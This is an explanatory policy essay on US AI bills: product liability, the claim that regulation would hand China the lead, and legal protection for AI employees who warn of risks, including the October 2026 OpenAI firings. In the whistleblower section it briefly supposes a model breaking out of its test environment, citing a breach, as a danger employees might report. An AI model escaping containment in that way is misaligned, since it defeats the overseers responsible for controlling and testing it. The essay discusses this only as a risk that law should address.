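Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. A serious economic argument for that view is that a developer would pay for the harm its system does but collect only part of the benefit, so it might hold back a product that does more good than harm. The bill's definition of AI is also broad enough to cover fairly ordinary machine-learning software from small firms that could not afford many lawsuits.

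In *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which could be unfair to developers and violate due process. Applying the bill retroactively would also do little for incentives, since a new penalty cannot change a release decision that a company has already made. The sponsors say they want more predictable rules, but the bill would let states keep stronger ones, so developers could still face different rules in different states. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, lists the bill as in committee.

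### Hawley's question about China

Hawley's last question to Toner was about the claim that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China. He said that for a year and a half witnesses had been telling the subcommittee that America mustn't lose this race, and that Congress had therefore better do "little to nothing". He asked her to explain why she disagreed. The argument he was describing needs several premises:

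1. It matters a great deal whether the United States stays ahead of China in AI.
2. China is close enough to overtake it if American companies slow down.
3. Regulation would slow American companies down.
4. China will not restrain its own companies in a similar way.
5. Therefore Congress should do little or nothing.

Toner broadly accepted the first premise, calling the competition "a very important consideration", and disputed the next three. She said China was scrambling to keep up while struggling with economic problems and American limits on its access to advanced chips. In her written statement, she called China "far from being poised to overtake the United States". She said China was regulating its own AI sector quite heavily. She thought light-touch rules need not slow American companies and could even help them. She cited surveys in which people were less likely to use a product if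 its description mentioned AI, and argued that regulation could make them trust it more.

The surveys are weak support because they measured distrust, not whether regulation would reduce it. Toner also told Blumenthal that badly designed, heavy-handed regulation can inhibit innovation "quite a lot", so her answer is a better defence of audits and transparency rules than of the licences in Hawley's framework. She said some of the companies' own staff wanted them to slow down, but any rule that slows them will delay some launches.

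A stronger reply is that the conclusion does not follow even if regulation slows development somewhat. Congress would still have to weigh the delay against the harm that regulation prevents, and a few weeks matter much less to a country that is years ahead than to one that is weeks ahead.

Saunders gave Blumenthal another reason to doubt the argument. If a foreign government steals an advanced American system before anyone understands its dangers, he said, the two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid the other would use it. He did not think America could have a lead "without being really careful about security". A thief who copies a trained model gets the benefit of all the money spent on it. Security rules might therefore slow researchers but still protect the American lead. Saunders also proposed limiting the burden of regulation by adding requirements only when tests show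 that a system has become dangerously capable.

### China's progress since the hearing

Toner's confidence about the American lead has held up only in part. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. R1 came about four months after o1, which Saunders had cited at the hearing as a sign of rapid progress. Late in 2026 the strongest publicly released models were still American, but the best Chinese ones were some months behind, a gap that makes it hard to defend the claim that China was "far from" overtaking the United States.

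This makes the second premise more plausible than it was in 2024, but it isn't evidence for the third. Congress never enacted the framework, so the effect of licensing on the American lead is untested.

At the September 2026 hearing, two senators urged caution about slowing AI development. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since America could fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ernst also wanted stronger safeguards, and neither senator made the argument for doing nothing that Hawley had described to Toner. Their point is a much stronger argument against a pause than against, say, a duty to pay for damage.

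Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy. He has a point about agents that threaten the state's control. But China's rules for chatbots mostly govern what they can tell the public, and a government can censor chatbots while rushing to develop other AI.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their leaders of putting growth, investment and the race with China ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, a New Voice of Ukraine article relaying an Axios story from November 2026.

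Hawley also takes the rivalry seriously, but he wants to keep the American lead by cutting China off. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban the import of AI technology from China and its export to China, and stop American companies from investing in Chinese AI or doing AI research with Chinese partners. The import ban might apply to Americans who download DeepSeek's free models. If it did, American researchers would lose a way to study their closest competitor, though Chinese researchers could still read whatever Americans publish.

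The AI LEAD Act has a milder provision that would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering AI systems there. This partly answers the complaint that liability would burden only American companies, although collecting damages from a company whose assets are in China could still be difficult.

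## Protection for employees who report risks

In his opening statement at the 2024 hearing, Hawley thanked the witnesses "for being willing to speak up". Near the end, Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had mentioned whistleblowers and invited the panel to say more. Hawley asked no questions on the subject, but eight months later he cosponsored a bill to protect whistleblowers.

### The gap in the law

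Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The United States has no single law that protects everyone in this way. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that one federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. At private companies, federal protection generally depends on the type of wrongdoing reported. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's goes further. Much risky AI development breaks no law, so an employee who warns about it may have no protection.

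An AI company that lies to its investors about a model's safety may be committing securities fraud, and federal law protects people who report such fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

If the company skips a safety test that it had adopted voluntarily, that is not illegal in itself. The engineer could argue that the company had misled investors by advertising the test, but would be risking their job on that argument.

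The engineer might also fear that a model could break out of its test environment. No rule mentions this danger, so there is no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face breach as an example and think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government of the risk beforehand.

Toner described the same problem to Blumenthal. According to Hendrix's transcript, she said that a potential whistleblower does not want to guess whether a problem is financial enough for the SEC to cover it, and that the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

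Congress could therefore narrow the gap by regulating AI development, since skipping a test becomes a violation once the law requires it. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework would have done this through its licensing conditions. But the framework did not protect people who reported such violations, so Congress would probably still have had to do that. New rules also can't cover dangers that lawmakers haven't thought of. Saunders wanted Congress to protect warnings about harm or risk to society even when nobody suspects a violation.

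### Leaving OpenAI

Saunders told Blumenthal that when he resigned, he found that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement to sign, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused would lose all their equity in OpenAI, and those who signed could not tell anyone that they had. This secrecy made it hard to know whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed.

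According to Sayidali and colleagues, Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from their promises unless the promises were mutual. Saunders was describing the terms he faced in February 2024, which OpenAI had dropped by the time he testified.

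The Maine Wire (2024) quoted a complaint about other terms, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their rights to whistleblower compensation and get permission before taking safety concerns to federal authorities. If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI's contracts discouraged reports to the government as well as public criticism.

Mitchell had nobody to ask about whistleblowing, so she taught herself when an employee may do it and when it would breach a confidentiality agreement. She wished employees could call an agency with hypothetical questions. She said a whistleblower faced a rich company and its lawyers alone, and might lose the salary needed to pay for a lawyer. She suggested that companies explain whistleblowing when new staff join. Saunders also wanted a clear point of contact, staffed by people who understood the issues and could act on them.

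### The "Right to Warn" letter

Saunders attached to his written statement a letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published in June 2024, under the title "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by withholding money or equity people have already earned.
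2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

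OpenAI had already partly met the first request. The fourth was much more contentious because it would sometimes let employees publish confidential material. The signatories limited it by saying that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should try that first. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go straight to the public.

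The letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If a company properly considered a warning but rejected it, the employee could think the process had failed while the company thought it had worked. The letter also asked for voluntary commitments, and Harris told senators that companies often fail to keep such commitments.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

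In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to give AI workers legal protection. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists Hawley as one of five original cosponsors. Blumenthal, who had raised the subject at the hearing, is not on that list or on the later one kept by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site.

The bill would cover employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It would protect them when they report either of two things:

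- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system
- an "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Workers would need a reasonable belief that the problem existed. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to address the problem. The bill would also protect people who assist official investigations, including those run by Congress.

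A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

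Under this bill, Saunders could have reported OpenAI's security holes without showing that they were illegal, and an agreement like the one he described could not have stopped him from telling Congress. The bill would also handle two of the engineer's three problems fairly well. Lying to investors about a model would probably count as a breach of federal law connected with AI. A model that might escape could count as a substantial and specific danger, if the engineer had good reason to fear it and the company had not responded properly.

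The skipped safety test is a harder case because an engineer who reports it may be unable to name a specific danger when the test was meant to find out whether the model is dangerous. The same wording could exclude broad worries about where AI is heading, such as Saunders's estimate of the chance of catastrophe within three years.

The bill went to the Senate health and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

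### Too narrow, or too broad?

Sayidali and colleagues called Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, but thought that neither it nor competing proposals addressed all the pressures that keep AI workers quiet. They compared it with financial regulation, where the SEC eventually wrote rules against the methods companies used to buy silence. The SEC also pays rewards for some successful tips, which the bill would not do. It also would not create the advice line Mitchell wanted or the specialist contact point Saunders asked for. It would reimburse legal costs only for workers who win, so it does little for someone who can't afford to start a case.

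The bill also doesn't protect people who go to the press or the public. A company could still pay a departing employee not to criticise it publicly, as long as the agreement let the employee speak to the authorities.

It is broader than California's SB 53, a state AI safety law from 2025. Sayidali and colleagues say that law protects warnings about danger only if the possible harm exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee would often struggle to show that a risk was that large before anything had gone wrong. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed who was eligible for protection.

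Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Publishing details of the security holes Saunders described could have helped someone steal GPT-4, and details of a dangerous-capabilities test might help someone misuse a model. If companies expected employees to share internal documents with outsiders whenever they judged it right, they might let fewer people see those documents, possibly excluding safety staff. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted part of this argument when they made an exception for trade secrets.

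These reasons support protecting particular information, but they don't justify banning criticism that reveals nothing confidential or requiring staff to ask permission before speaking to a regulator. The bill's list of recipients is a reasonable compromise, since officials can examine confidential evidence without publishing it. However, the list leaves out independent safety researchers, an omission that became important in October 2026.

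### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

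Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

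The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October about its security also asked about the firings. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

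The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Using disappearing messages could break a rule on handling sensitive information even if the messages contained nothing confidential, because the company would have no record to check. The firings would then be consistent with OpenAI's policy, though not necessarily proportionate. The missing messages also make it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence and for OpenAI to prove a leak.

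If the Act had been in force, the researchers would have qualified as former employees, but their conversations with METR and Redwood probably would not have counted as protected reports. Neither organisation is a regulator, a law enforcement agency or part of Congress. Korbak might argue that METR was working for OpenAI with authority to investigate, so the bill's provision on internal reports would cover conversations with METR. METR's independence weakens that argument, and it would be weaker for private chats with Greenblatt.

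The researchers would have a better case if they had raised a specific danger with their managers and OpenAI had fired them partly for that. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from a law protecting aviation workers. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. OpenAI could try to meet that standard with evidence that it had fired other people for similar messages when no safety concern was involved. The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI could meet it.

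Congress could fill this gap by adding outside evaluators to the list of recipients, but it would have to decide who counts as one. It could limit the protection to evaluators the developer has brought in, or to auditors licensed under a scheme like the one Toner proposed. The first option would cover Korbak's work with METR, but neither would protect an employee who sent confidential files to any researcher they trusted.

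Hawley does not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissals. He has a clear reason to take an interest, since his September letter to Altman complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little information, and Korbak says he lost his job over his contact with one of those organisations. Kapko reports that the letter also cited insiders' warnings, including social media posts by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment research there. The bill Hawley cosponsored would not protect a public post. It would have protected Hubinger if he had sent his warning to Hawley's office and the warning had met the bill's test of a specific danger.
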